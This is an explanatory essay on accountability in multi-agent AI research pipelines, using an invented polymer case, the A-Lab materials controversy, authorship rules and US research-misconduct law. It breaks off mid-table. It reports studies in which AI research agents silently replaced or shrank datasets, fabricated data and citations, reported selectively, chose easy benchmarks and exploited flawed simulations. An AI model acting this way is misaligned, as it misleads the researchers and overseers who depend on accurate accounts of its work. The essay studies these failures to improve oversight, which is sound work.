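# Governing multi-agent scientific systems: accountability, reproducibility standards and interoperability protocols

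## How a multi-agent research pipeline works and who takes part in it

A multi-agent research pipeline is a set of AI agents that divide up the stages of a research project and pass work to one another. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and using tools over many steps. For example, it might search a database, write and run code, read the output and decide what to try next. One agent may read papers while another proposes hypotheses and a third analyses measurements.

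Attempts to automate science are much older than the language models behind today's agents. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces them to DENDRAL, a 1960s Stanford program that inferred the structure of molecules from chemical data. By the 2000s, King's robot Adam was choosing and carrying out physical experiments in yeast genetics. Language models have since made such systems far more general, because one model can summarise papers, write analysis software and pass instructions to laboratory equipment.

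Multi-agent pipelines have also increased the number of parties involved in research. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe AI scientists as systems of several agents and several principals, with chains of delegation that can cross institutional boundaries. A principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. An agent may take instructions from another agent, but a person or organisation at the top of the chain started the work.

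### An invented example

The following case is invented.

A university chemistry group wants an additive that keeps a packaging polymer flexible in the cold. Its lead scientist uses a public grant to license research agents from a software vendor, which built them on another company's language model. The agents read the literature, propose a compound and write a protocol for making it. A commercial cloud laboratory, which carries out experiments ordered remotely as code, makes the compound and returns measurements. The agents draft a paper, and a journal publishes it with the group's members as authors.

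In branch A, the additive does not work the way the published paper reports. A manufacturer relies on the paper, changes its production line and loses money.

In branch B, the protocol calls for a reaction that runs out of control in the cloud laboratory and injures a technician.

### From literature search to review

*A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) analyses more than 50 systems and divides the research process into six stages, from literature review to finished manuscript. It treats analysis as part of execution and review as part of writing, though many systems assign analysis and review to separate agents.

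The polymer project begins with a literature agent. It collects papers on similar additives, ranks them by relevance, and extracts the compounds, test conditions and measured values. It then passes on a structured file containing tables of findings, with each entry linked to its source paper, and a list of apparent gaps in the research.

Hypothesis agents work from that file. In one common arrangement, a generator agent proposes ideas, a critic agent looks for flaws and a verifier agent checks for consistency. The agents exchange messages until they have a set of candidate compounds. The system then scores each candidate for novelty, feasibility and likely impact, and the highest-scoring candidates go forward.

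A design agent turns a hypothesis such as "this compound should keep the polymer flexible at −30 °C" into a protocol that a laboratory can carry out, often with code attached. It specifies the variables, quantities, temperatures, order of steps and the measurement that will determine success. Tie and colleagues also include record-keeping in this role, with a log of every parameter and software version.

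Execution converts the protocol into commands. For a purely computational project, that means running the code. In the polymer case, the commands go to the cloud laboratory, which returns measurements and a log of what the machines did. Agents reach databases and instruments through shared protocols such as MCP (Model Context Protocol). In *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026), Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, announced a specification through which agents can operate microscopes, liquid handlers and robotic arms in parallel.

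Next, an analysis agent interprets the data. In Robin, a system that Ghareeb and colleagues at the research organisation FutureHouse published in *Nature* in May 2026, this agent is called Finch and works alongside two literature agents, Crow and Falcon. Finch interprets laboratory results such as RNA sequencing and proposes follow-up experiments, according to Clinical Laboratory International. The work can therefore return from analysis to design several times before anyone writes a paper. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments, robots carry them out and the results guide the next choice.

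A writing agent then turns the logs, results and literature tables into a draft with plots, captions and citations. A reviewer agent returns comments and scores, and the writing agent revises the draft. In Claude Science, Anthropic's workbench for researchers, a reviewer agent audits citations and calculations before publication, Quartz reported in July 2026. Anthropic says every output also carries an auditable history of how the system made it. A reviewer agent can find an arithmetic slip in the polymer paper, but it cannot tell from the manuscript that somebody mislabelled a sample.

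### Tool, analyst, scientist

How much of this happens without a person varies a great deal. A common yardstick has three levels, which Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, took over from earlier surveys. Their report is the AISLE roadmap, a July 2026 plan by researchers from US national laboratories, universities and industry for linking autonomous laboratories, with 18 milestones. (AISLE stands for Autonomous Interconnected Science Lab Ecosystem.)

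A system at the *tool* level carries out well-defined tasks under direct supervision. In the polymer project, it might predict the flexibility of one compound that a chemist has named. An *analyst* works within boundaries that people set. Given a library of compounds, it decides which to examine and how. A *scientist* forms hypotheses and proposes new lines of inquiry on its own. It might drop additives altogether and suggest changing the polymer.

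The scale measures who chooses the questions and barely covers who does the bench work. King's classification is more useful for that. In his terms, an agentic scientific system plans and executes long computational workflows and may run no physical experiments, whereas a self-driving laboratory runs physical experiments but only within a defined domain. A system can therefore rank high on intellectual independence and do no laboratory work, or rank low and do a lot of it. The level can also differ between steps of one pipeline, which matters for accountability because a single label for the whole pipeline doesn't show which decisions a person made.

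### Where systems stood in late 2026

In July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues wrote that there was "no verified instance" of an agent autonomously making a genuinely novel discovery and validating it by experiment from end to end. By their account, the best-funded efforts each fell short in a different way: the systems that reasoned most independently still needed people to run the experiments, other scientists had contested the novelty claims of the systems most independent at synthesis, and the systems that completed the full research cycle without people did so only on computers.

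Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a campaign from the following month in which two Claude models designed minibinders, small proteins that latch onto a target protein. People chose the task. Anthropic supplied a long prompt, internet access, computing time and publicly available protein-design models, then gave no further scientific guidance. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested 1,320 designs, of which 354 bound, covering 14 of 15 targets. Overall hit rates ranged from 22.6% to 35.1% depending on the model and set-up, compared with a typical 10 to 15%. Because outside firms did the measuring, those rates do not depend on Claude's own judgement. People still approved network and code requests, fixed infrastructure problems and ordered the designs from the laboratories.

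Anthropic's next result looks more like a discovery in the ordinary sense. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, which the company posted on 23 September 2026, reports that agents found an unusual enzyme system with "only high-level direction from our scientists". The system is encoded in the DNA of bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Its enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. Beside the enzyme's gene are a partner gene and an array of evenly spaced repeats, a layout that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing.

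Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, describes how a team gave Claude a single task, to search 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins for reverse transcriptase systems that nobody had described. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and the agents opened new tasks as they went. They worked for 21.5 hours without human input, over 949 agent sessions (often quoted as 950 agents). The search found roughly 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases and 3,564 families of possible partners, which the agents scored. They sent 19 reports to the human scientists. The discovery came from a side investigation, in which an agent reading raw DNA next to an odd enzyme noticed a repeating pattern. The agent counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed its report.

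That side path is the scientifically interesting part. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that conventional software sorts sequences by predefined features, so it misses oddities outside them. Until now, human experts have had to find these oddities by looking at the data, and they cannot look at billions of sequences.

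The result falls short of the July statement on validation, though. Anthropic's scientists ran laboratory tests, which showed that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs but not that the enzyme is active or that it acts on those RNAs. The system's function is unknown.

The novelty is also disputed. O'Donnell, in MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026), reported that the announcement had angered some biologists. According to one widely shared post, finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had already found this pattern, and wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations with Claude, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). Anthropic denies this. Settling such a question requires provenance, the record of which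 data, tools, models and actors produced a result, and in what order. Yoon and colleagues have transcripts of the agents' sessions, but these do not cover what went into the model beforehand.

The September result therefore does not refute the July statement, but an older robot, Adam, is a stronger challenge to it. King writes that Adam, in work published in 2009, was the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously through cycles of hypothesis, physical experiment and interpretation. If he is right, and he is judging his own robot, the roadmap's executive summary is too broad in saying that "no system" has done this. The fuller version of the claim refers to agents, in a passage about systems built on language models. Adam instead used formal logic to reason about yeast genes, and could not have switched to studying polymer additives. The two claims are compatible if the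 roadmap's claim covers only agents built on language models.

The roadmap and Tomašev and colleagues both conclude that testing is now the bottleneck. Ideas have become easy to produce, but synthesis, measurement and clinical trials have not become easy to carry out. Tomašev and colleagues expect fields that can check results by computer to advance faster than others. In the enzyme search, for example, less than a day of agent work left biologists with an open-ended programme of experiments.

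### The chain of actors

Eight kinds of actor can contribute to one result.

| Actor | What it supplies or decides | In the polymer example |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The underlying AI model, its training and its built-in restrictions | The language-model company |
| System builder | The agents' roles, instructions, tools and internal checks | The software vendor |
| Tool and data suppliers | Databases, prediction models, analysis software | Makers of the chemical databases the agents search |
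| Laboratory operator | Instruments, staff, safety rules, the choice to accept or refuse a job | The cloud laboratory |
| Research institution | Employment, oversight, purchasing, misconduct procedures | The university |
| Lead scientist | The question, the approvals, the decision to publish | The head of the group |
| Funder | Money and the conditions attached to it | The public agency behind the grant |
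| Publisher | Peer review, disclosure rules, corrections and retractions | The journal |

One organisation can fill several of these roles. For the enzyme result, Anthropic developed the model, employed the scientists, ran the laboratory and published the announcement on its own website, so an outsider with a complaint has only one organisation to contact. The protein campaign also involved outside organisations, which supplied the design models, and two outside testing companies. In the polymer example, a different party fills each role and sees only part of the work. The vendor may never learn what its agents ordered from the cloud laboratory, and the laboratory may never learn what the order was for.

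Companies are also taking on more of the research pipeline. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues count industry as a primary actor by 2026. They cite Lila Sciences, which raised roughly $500 million to build robotic laboratories, and Periodic Labs, which raised a $300 million seed round for materials discovery.

### Flaws, harms and who answers for them

A flawed result is wrong or goes beyond its evidence, while a harmful one causes injury or loss. Often a result is only one of these. A false paper that nobody uses may do no damage beyond wasting readers' time, and a correct protocol can still hurt someone. In branch B, for example, the runaway reaction might yield exactly the compound the agents predicted. In branch A, the flawed result is also harmful because it causes a loss when the manufacturer relies on it.

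Repeating the analysis would not necessarily expose the flaw in branch A. Reproducibility means obtaining the same result again from the same data, code and settings, and an analysis with a mislabelled sample gives the same result every time. Replicability means reaching a consistent result in a new study with new data. The additive would fail in that new study, but somebody would have to pay for the study first.

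Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for an outcome, and to bear consequences for it. Liability is the narrower legal duty to compensate for harm or to submit to a penalty or court order. In branch A, the lead scientist may have to explain the error to the university and retract the paper without owing the manufacturer anything. In branch B, a company might have to compensate the technician even though no individual did anything a colleague would call misconduct.

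An autonomous system can also cause harm when no person had enough control or knowledge to deserve the blame, which is called a responsibility gap. Branch B comes close to one if the vendor never saw the protocol, the lead scientist approved it without the expertise to spot the hazard, and the laboratory ran it exactly as ordered.

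## How errors arise and pass through a pipeline unnoticed

A false result often begins as a small mistake or a shortcut at one step. The next agent treats that step's output as fact and builds on it, so the finished paper can be internally consistent but wrong.

### Where false results come from

One common cause is leaked data. Researchers judge a prediction model on a test set, data kept out of its training. If some of those data slip into training, the score reflects what the model memorized rather than how well it predicts. In the polymer project, the agents might report that their model predicts flexibility almost perfectly when most of the test compounds were in its training data. Leakage can also make a known compound look new. Microsoft presented TaCr2O6 as a novel compound predicted by MatterGen, its AI model for designing materials, but *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials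 predictions* (2026) reports that the compound was already in MatterGen's training data.

Selective reporting can mislead even when all the data are sound. Suppose an agent tests 20 useless additives against the usual statistical threshold, which a useless additive passes by chance 5% of the time. The chance that at least one looks effective is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the paper reports only an additive that passed, readers cannot tell the result from a real effect. Human researchers report selectively too, but an agent can run thousands of experiments in hours, as Mo (2026) points out in *Position*, so it has far more chances to find a fluke.

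Agents also invent references and data. A language model produces likely text, and a reference that does not exist can look as likely as a real one. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues note that fabricated citations have appeared even in papers accepted by leading venues. An agent may make up a dataset to get a program running, then leave it in place for the real experiment.

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the work that the score is meant to measure. A simulation of the polymer might return unrealistically good values for molecules it models badly, and an agent searching for the best value would select those molecules. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents are particularly good at finding such flaws, and they recommend using simulations to filter ideas before an experiment, never to replace one.

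Software can also misread an instrument that is working properly, which is what happened at A-Lab.

Few of these mistakes stop a program from running. Mo cites a 2025 study that rated 35% of code from language models as less robust than human code, mostly because it lacked checks for unusual conditions. Without those checks, a program can keep running and return a wrong number. A scientist who doubts a colleague's number can ask where it came from, and the colleague has a reason to answer accurately because their reputation is at stake. An agent will also answer, but its account may not match what it did.

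### The A-Lab case

A-Lab is a self-driving laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that makes inorganic powders. Its parts are specialised programs rather than language-model agents, but they pass results to one another in much the same way.

The team picked its targets from the Materials Project, a database of computed crystal structures. It chose compounds that looked stable in calculations and were missing from the main catalogue of known crystals. Models trained on published recipes proposed ingredients and a temperature. Robots then mixed the powders, heated them and X-rayed the product. If the target made up half of the product or less, an algorithm could plan another attempt.

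The results depended on interpreting the X-ray patterns correctly. A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on the arrangement of its atoms, which produces a pattern of peaks. A neural network proposed which compounds the powder contained. Another program then carried out Rietveld refinement, adjusting a model of each crystal until the calculated pattern matched the measured one as closely as possible. This second program had little preparation for 58 unfamiliar targets. The team had trained it on eight patterns, all from samples of a single compound, and tested it on three mixtures of two others, according to the supplement to the corrected paper.

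*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) reported that A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 71%. The team knew of no earlier reported synthesis for 52 of the targets.

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon objected on social media. He and Leslie Schoop of Princeton then led a full re-analysis, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). It covered the 41 compounds and two more that A-Lab's staff had obtained by treating samples further by hand. The team concluded that none of the 43 was new. In seven cases the target made up less than half of the product. The team found at least one problem with the original analysis of 35 of the other 36.

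| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The model fits the X-ray pattern very poorly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted | 8 |
| No evidence separates the predicted compound from a known, disordered one | 24 |
| The compound was already in the catalogue | 3 |

The most common problem concerns disorder. In an ordered crystal of magnesium and nickel, for example, each metal occupies its own positions in a repeating pattern, while in a disordered one the two metals share the same positions at random. Standard stability calculations need a definite atom at every position, so the Materials Project catalogue contains only ordered versions. A search for compounds missing from the catalogue will therefore find ordered versions of materials that chemists have long known in disordered form. Leeman and colleagues think this explains about two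 thirds of the claimed successes.

Chemists reported a disordered version of Mg3MnNi3O8 in 1995. Ordering the magnesium and nickel should raise one X-ray peak from 33% to 59% of the height of the tallest, but the peak that A-Lab measured was much lower than the ordered model required. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays so similarly that the ordered and disordered versions of Sn2Sb2Pb4O13 give almost identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues could explain A-Lab's data for this material with tin oxide and a known compound from the Naples yellow family. They had rebuilt A-Lab's patterns from the published graphs, and they do not present their own fits as definitive.

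Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led the project, had already replied to Palgrave's first objections. In December 2023 he posted further data that he argued confirmed the compounds, Chemistry World (2024) reported. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, the new evidence supported the claim that the products contained the right ingredients. But ordered and disordered versions of a compound have the same ingredients, so this could not show that the materials were new. Ceder accepted that a person could do a better refinement, but wrote that the aim was "to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve".

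In 2026 Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published an *Author Correction* that changed their paper's main numbers and retitled it *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

| | 2023 version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Made | 41 | 36 |
| Inconclusive | 0 | 4 |
| Not obtained | 17 | 17 |
| Success rate | 71% | 63% |
| Recipes that produced their target | 37% of 355 | 30% of 353 |
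| Earlier reports | None known for 52 targets | Same or closely related compositions known for many targets |

The team dropped one compound, Zn2Cr3FeO8, because it had been in the training data by mistake. It moved four others to "inconclusive" because their X-ray patterns could also come from known compounds. The remaining set of 36 differs from the 36 that Leeman and colleagues criticised, which included Zn2Cr3FeO8 and the two compounds that needed extra work by hand.

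In the correction, Szymanski and colleagues concede most of what the critics wanted on novelty. They say that "novel" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science, and that readers could misinterpret the word. That definition is hard to reconcile with the 2023 text, which called the targets "unreported".

The team has not conceded that A-Lab failed to make its targets. It refitted the X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers assessed the work. The team says that in each of the 36 cases, the fit is satisfactory only when it includes the target. However, the corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of the target as a success, so a sample can pass this test and still be a material that chemists already knew. Many samples also contain prominent by-products. Both sides were reinterpreting the same X-ray patterns, so some of the identifications are still open to argument.

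The demonstration that robots could run hundreds of syntheses with little human help still stands. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that the approach deserved high-level publication but that a knowledgeable person still had to work out what the robots had made. The copy of the corrected paper in PubMed Central, a public archive, still carries a one-line summary with the old claim that A-Lab made 41 novel compounds, so a literature agent that reads only summaries would pick up the wrong number.

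### Controlled tests of AI research systems

Outside chemists found A-Lab's errors by checking its work. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, designed tests to reveal particular errors in two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which take a machine-learning task and return a finished paper. The task, which they invented so that no model could have seen it in training, involved finding the hidden rule that sorts strings of coloured shapes into "accept" and "reject".

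In one test, the systems had to choose four datasets from a list of 20. The datasets had meaningless code names and appeared in a new random order each time. Agent Laboratory used the first four on the list in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice. When the list included the best existing score for each dataset, The AI Scientist v2 made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest of five groups, compared with 18.0% when the scores were absent. Choosing easy datasets can make a paper's reported accuracy look impressive even when every sentence in the paper is true.

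Luo and colleagues also checked whether Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 peeked at the test answers. They flipped 20% or 30% of the answers at random. A system that hasn't seen the answers can't predict the flips, so its score should be at most about 80% or 70%. Neither system peeked. One of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs scored 71% against a ceiling of 70%, but its code showed that it had used only part of the data. Another run replaced the data with a set it made up, to save time according to the logs. The papers from these two runs didn't mention the changes. The AI Scientist v2 reduced or replaced the data in five runs, and its papers sometimes failed to say so.

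Luo and colleagues found no sign that the systems reported only the most flattering measure of success, although the order in which the instructions listed the measures affected which ones the systems chose. The systems' choice of which experiment to write up was a bigger problem. The researchers took five experiments, ranked from best to worst, and reversed their test scores while leaving the other results unchanged. Both systems reported selectively, favouring experiments with high test scores even when the training or validation results were weak.

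Luo and colleagues tested whether a language model could tell if a project contained one of these faults. Given only the paper, it was right 51% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. A journal that receives only the polymer paper is therefore badly placed to spot the problem, and having the logs and code would make detection more likely but not certain.

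Both systems date from 2025 and used models weaker than newer ones, so these rates may not hold for current pipelines. But the selection flaw could easily persist, because a better model does not help if the system still shows it the test scores before it chooses.

### What several agents add

When agents divide up the work, later stages build on earlier decisions. Agent Laboratory moves from literature review through data preparation and experiments to a report. In a pilot study, Luo and colleagues found that Agent Laboratory kept the datasets it had chosen through every later stage. The AI Scientist v2 also generally followed the plan in its first idea file through to the finished paper. A poor early choice of dataset would therefore tend to remain in the final paper.

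Agents could also pick up bad habits from each other, because language models tend to follow the examples in their input. Suppose the polymer project's analysis agent drops some inconvenient measurements and the coordinating agent accepts the result. The next agents now have an example of that shortcut being accepted, and they may take it too. Testing each agent on its own would not reveal this problem.

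Given these results, it is risky to assume that a team of agents will behave as well as each agent does when tested alone. Suppose the polymer project's analysis agent drops some inconvenient measurements and the coordinating agent accepts the result. The next agents then have an example of what gets accepted, and removing the bad analysis may not undo its influence on them.

Teams can also fail because nobody acts on a problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, November 2026) studied why teams of agents can behave less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams did less checking, and they ignored or deflected problems more often.

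If the other agents in a pipeline check less because a reviewer agent comes at the end, adding the reviewer helps less than the pipeline's designers expect.

### How small error rates compound

A pipeline can be unreliable even when each of its steps is reliable. If each of *n* steps goes right with probability *p*, independently of the others, they all go right with probability *pⁿ*. For 20 steps that are each 98% reliable, that is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about 33% of runs contain at least one error. Some of those errors will not affect the conclusion, so 33% is not the share of false papers.

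Checking helps a great deal if the checks are independent. Suppose a check after each step catches 80% of errors. The rate of uncaught errors per step falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the share of 20-step runs with at least one uncaught error falls to 1 − 0.996²⁰, or 7.7%. A second check of the same quality after each step lowers that share to 1.6%.

Now suppose that the agents and their checkers share a blind spot, so that half of all errors look correct to every checker, and that each checker catches 80% of the rest.

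| Checks after each step | Runs with an uncaught error, independent checks | Runs with an uncaught error, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% |
| One | 7.7% | 21% |
| Two | 1.6% | 19% |

The extra check achieves almost nothing when the agents share a blind spot. The figure of one half is illustrative, but some overlap is likely because agents in one pipeline may run on the same model with different instructions. If the model's training leads one agent to make a false claim about polymers, the critic is likely to accept it.

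Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that a critic agent can re-rank the ideas a model has proposed but does not make the model more likely to propose ideas it rarely generates. They cite a study in which the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance in task success, compared with 1.5% for the arrangement of agents and tools around it.

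Using another company's model may not fully solve this. Bisht and colleagues gave hypothesis-writing tasks to 12 models from four providers and found that the models' answers converged. They suggest this is partly because human raters steer models towards familiar answers during training, and because a model trained on another's output can inherit its biases. The result makes it more likely that the models share blind spots, but the experiment did not measure whether they make the same mistakes.

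A-Lab had the same weakness, even though its programs did not share a language model. The refinement program started from the compounds the neural network proposed, and the target structures came from a database with no disordered crystals. A better match between the calculated and measured patterns could not reveal a compound that was not a candidate in either program. Palgrave and Schoop caught the problem because they knew about disordered crystals and looked for them.

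## Authorship and research misconduct rules when AI does the work

Palgrave and Schoop could show what was wrong with A-Lab's paper, but they could not correct it or rule on anyone's conduct. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership organisation for journals and publishers, leaves journal editors to judge whether a paper is reliable and the authors' employer to judge whether they are to blame. The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Guidance from COPE* (2026) quotes COPE's guidance that editors who are confident an article is unreliable should retract it without waiting for the employer to finish its investigation.

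In branch A, the journal could therefore retract the polymer paper while the university was still investigating. Both the journal and the university would begin with the listed authors.

### Why an AI system cannot be an author

Many medical journals follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four conditions, and an author must meet all of them:

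- a substantial contribution to the study's conception or design, or to its data
- drafting the paper, or reviewing its intellectual content critically
- approval of the final version
- agreement to be accountable for the whole work, so that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity

The agents in the polymer project arguably meet the first two conditions, since they designed the protocol, analysed the data and wrote the draft. They can also generate a statement that they approve the paper and agree to be accountable, but it would be worthless because the university cannot discipline an agent and the vendor may have replaced the model by the time a reader complains.

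ICMJE excludes AI tools from authorship because they "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". COPE (2023) gives much the same reason in its position statement, and adds that AI tools cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licences because they are not legal entities. A legislature could remove this legal obstacle by giving AI systems some form of legal status, but an agent would still have nothing to lose from a retraction.

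Agents cannot be held accountable for their share of the work, so the human authors are responsible for all of it. COPE holds authors fully responsible even for the parts an AI tool produced. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* tells them to review the output carefully, to make sure it contains no plagiarism, and never to cite AI-generated material as a primary source.

Authors must also disclose what the AI did, both in the cover letter and in the paper. They report help with writing in the acknowledgments, and the use of AI for data collection, analysis or figures in the methods. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* extends the duty to reviewers and editors, who must name the tool they used and its purpose. ICMJE's examples are chatbots and image creators, which usually help with one task at a time, but a full disclosure for a pipeline like the polymer project would cover almost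 every part of the paper.

ICMJE and COPE have since taken different approaches to AI. In January 2026, ICMJE (2026) added a separate section on AI and revised its guidance on misconduct. COPE's new Code of Conduct, also introduced in 2026, has no separate provision on AI. It relies on general principles such as transparency and accountability, with more detailed guidance where needed. Natalie Ridgway, COPE's executive officer, told The Scholarly Kitchen that specific references might be out of date by publication, and that journals differ in how much AI use they accept. The general wording should last longer, but it gives editors less help with a paper that agents mostly wrote.

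### The duties of scientists who use agents

In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, a review in *Frontiers in Genetics*, Pennock (2026) argues that AI agents that can carry out research on their own cannot be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible for their contributions. Pennock also rejects calling them "scientists". In Pennock's view, the scientists who use them must oversee them carefully, disclose accurately what they contributed, and answer questions and concerns from other scientists and the public.

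In the polymer project, all three duties fall on the university group, although the software vendor wrote the agents' instructions and chose their internal checks. Pennock leaves the obligation to monitor, audit and evaluate agents' performance as a topic for future research. A research group could hardly do this work alone, because it sees only its own runs.

Overseeing agents is difficult in practice because many systems give people few chances to intervene. *AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems* (Emami, Willard and colleagues, 2026) sorts 19 research systems by the main way people give them feedback. In seven, people set the question and then assess the finished product.

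Agents do not necessarily ask for help either, even when they have a tool for it. Emami and colleagues gave an agent running on GPT-5-mini ten discovery tasks and a tool for asking its user questions. With general encouragement to ask, the agent used the tool only once across all ten tasks and tended to make assumptions when something it needed was missing. When its instructions required a question before every action, it asked 92 questions, and its score fell from 0.36 to 0.24. The replies were only automatic prompts to continue, so the fall does not show that real supervision makes agents perform worse. GPT-5-mini is also much weaker than the models of late 2026.

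### New human roles and work that nobody can check

Tomašev and colleagues agree that AI systems should not be authors, but they argue that authorship rules overlook new kinds of human work, such as overseeing a model, designing its prompts and setting the limits of its search. They fear that credit and money will therefore go unfairly to a few people.

Under ICMJE's conditions, general supervision of a research group does not by itself make someone an author, and it is unclear whether supervising a group of agents should count for more. If a technician in the polymer group wrote the rule that limits reaction temperatures, the paper might not mention the technician at all. That omission matters for blame as well as credit, because after the accident in branch B an investigator would want to speak to whoever set the limit.

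Tomašev and colleagues propose machine-readable statements that distinguish the types and levels of human participation, ideally with each contribution recorded automatically. They accept that calculating exactly how much each contributor added may be impossible. Journals could make a simpler change now by asking who set the agents' limits. ICMJE already encourages them to publish who did what, so they would not need to change their definition of an author.

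Lotz and Wenzel, two researchers at Fraunhofer MEVIS, a German institute for digital medicine, raise a more basic objection in *Research with AI Agents* (2026): "only those who are actually able to check can bear responsibility". Often people cannot check, because the logs of a complex system are too long to read and a model's explanation of its answer does not reliably reflect how it got there. People also tend to accept what automated systems tell them.

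Lotz and Wenzel suggest validating the parts of a system separately. A hospital laboratory tests a new analyser against reference samples and then trusts it without repeating the test for every patient. Researchers could validate a database search or an image-analysis model this way, because each has a fixed task. The agent's choice of which tool to use and what to feed into it changes with every question, so researchers could not validate it the same way and people would still have to review it. A record that ties each step to a named source shortens the review.

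Lotz and Wenzel conclude that researchers remain responsible because they decide what to delegate and how to review it. This standard is more workable than expecting the lead scientist to verify every number. A scientist who publishes a simulation result that nobody in the group could check would be responsible for the decision to rely on it. The standard also limits what a group should delegate, because if nobody can review a step, the group needs a validated tool for it or should not base a conclusion on it.

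### What counts as misconduct in US law

A false paper is not necessarily misconduct. Part 93 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets the test for US health research. It applies to research funded by Public Health Service agencies such as the National Institutes of Health (NIH), according to National Law Review's *Long-Awaited Changes to Research Misconduct Rules Have Arrived* (2024). Suppose the polymer is for vaccine packaging and the grant came from NIH.

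The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) revised the rule in 2024, for the first time since 2005. HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) applies the new version to allegations that institutions receive from 1 January 2026. To find misconduct, a university must establish three things, each as more likely than not:

1. Someone committed fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.
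2. That person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.
3. The conduct was a significant departure from the accepted practices of the research community.

Fabrication means making up data or results and recording or reporting them. Falsification means manipulating equipment or processes, or changing or leaving out data, so that the record misrepresents the research. Plagiarism means using another person's ideas, results or words without proper credit. Schaefer, Phillips and Folliard, in *Long-Awaited Changes to Research Misconduct Rules Have Arrived*, note that the definition of research misconduct covers proposing, performing and reviewing research as well as reporting it.

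Agents can produce fabricated, falsified and plagiarized work. Agent Laboratory, for example, fabricated a dataset in one of its test runs. Emami and colleagues cite an expert review that found noticeable plagiarism in 36% of papers written by language models and AI research systems.

The 2005 rule did not define "intentionally", "knowingly" or "recklessly". Under the new definitions in Foley & Lardner's *Research Misconduct*, acting intentionally means aiming to carry out the act, and acting knowingly means being aware of it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Recklessly* (2024) defines acting recklessly as acting with "indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism".

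Honest error is not misconduct. HHS proposed to define the term but dropped the definition after most commenters on it called it unnecessary. It also dropped a plan to stop universities from finding honest error before a full investigation, so a university can clear a researcher at the inquiry stage, which normally lasts up to 90 days. A full investigation can last up to 180 days, or longer with an extension.

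HHS expects about 230 of these cases a year and estimates that the rule's requirements will take institutions about 961 hours per case, or roughly $106,000 at the department's own hourly rate. If agents greatly increase the number of suspect papers, universities may not be able to investigate them all in this way.

### When an agent invents data

Suppose the cloud laboratory's file of measurements at −30 °C arrives damaged. The analysis agent fills the gap with plausible values, the writing agent reports them as measurements, and the lead scientist approves the paper without opening the data.

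The paper now contains made-up data. A report that recommends a finding of misconduct must name the individuals who committed it, and an AI agent does not count as one. The case therefore depends on the lead scientist, who neither intended the fabrication nor knew about it. The only remaining ground for a finding is recklessness, which requires that the scientist knew of the risk and was indifferent to it.

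Read literally, the definition covers only *known* risks, not those a careful person would have known about. It therefore protects a scientist who had no idea that agents invent data, however naive that was. Such ignorance is harder to claim in late 2026, when ICMJE's guidance warns that AI output can be wrong. Still, knowing that AI makes mistakes is not quite the same as knowing that it might fabricate measurements. A university would have a stronger case with specific evidence, such as a vendor warning, an earlier incident in the same group or a log message that the data file was unreadable.

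HHS's draft described recklessness as acting "without proper caution despite a known risk", but HHS later changed the wording to refer to indifference. Under the draft, a scientist who checked three values out of 200 and missed the invented ones might have been reckless. It is harder to call that scientist indifferent, because they made a genuine, if inadequate, check.

The following table applies the definitions to four versions of the case. The outcomes are likely readings of the rule.

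| What the lead scientist knew and did | Likely outcome |
|---|---|
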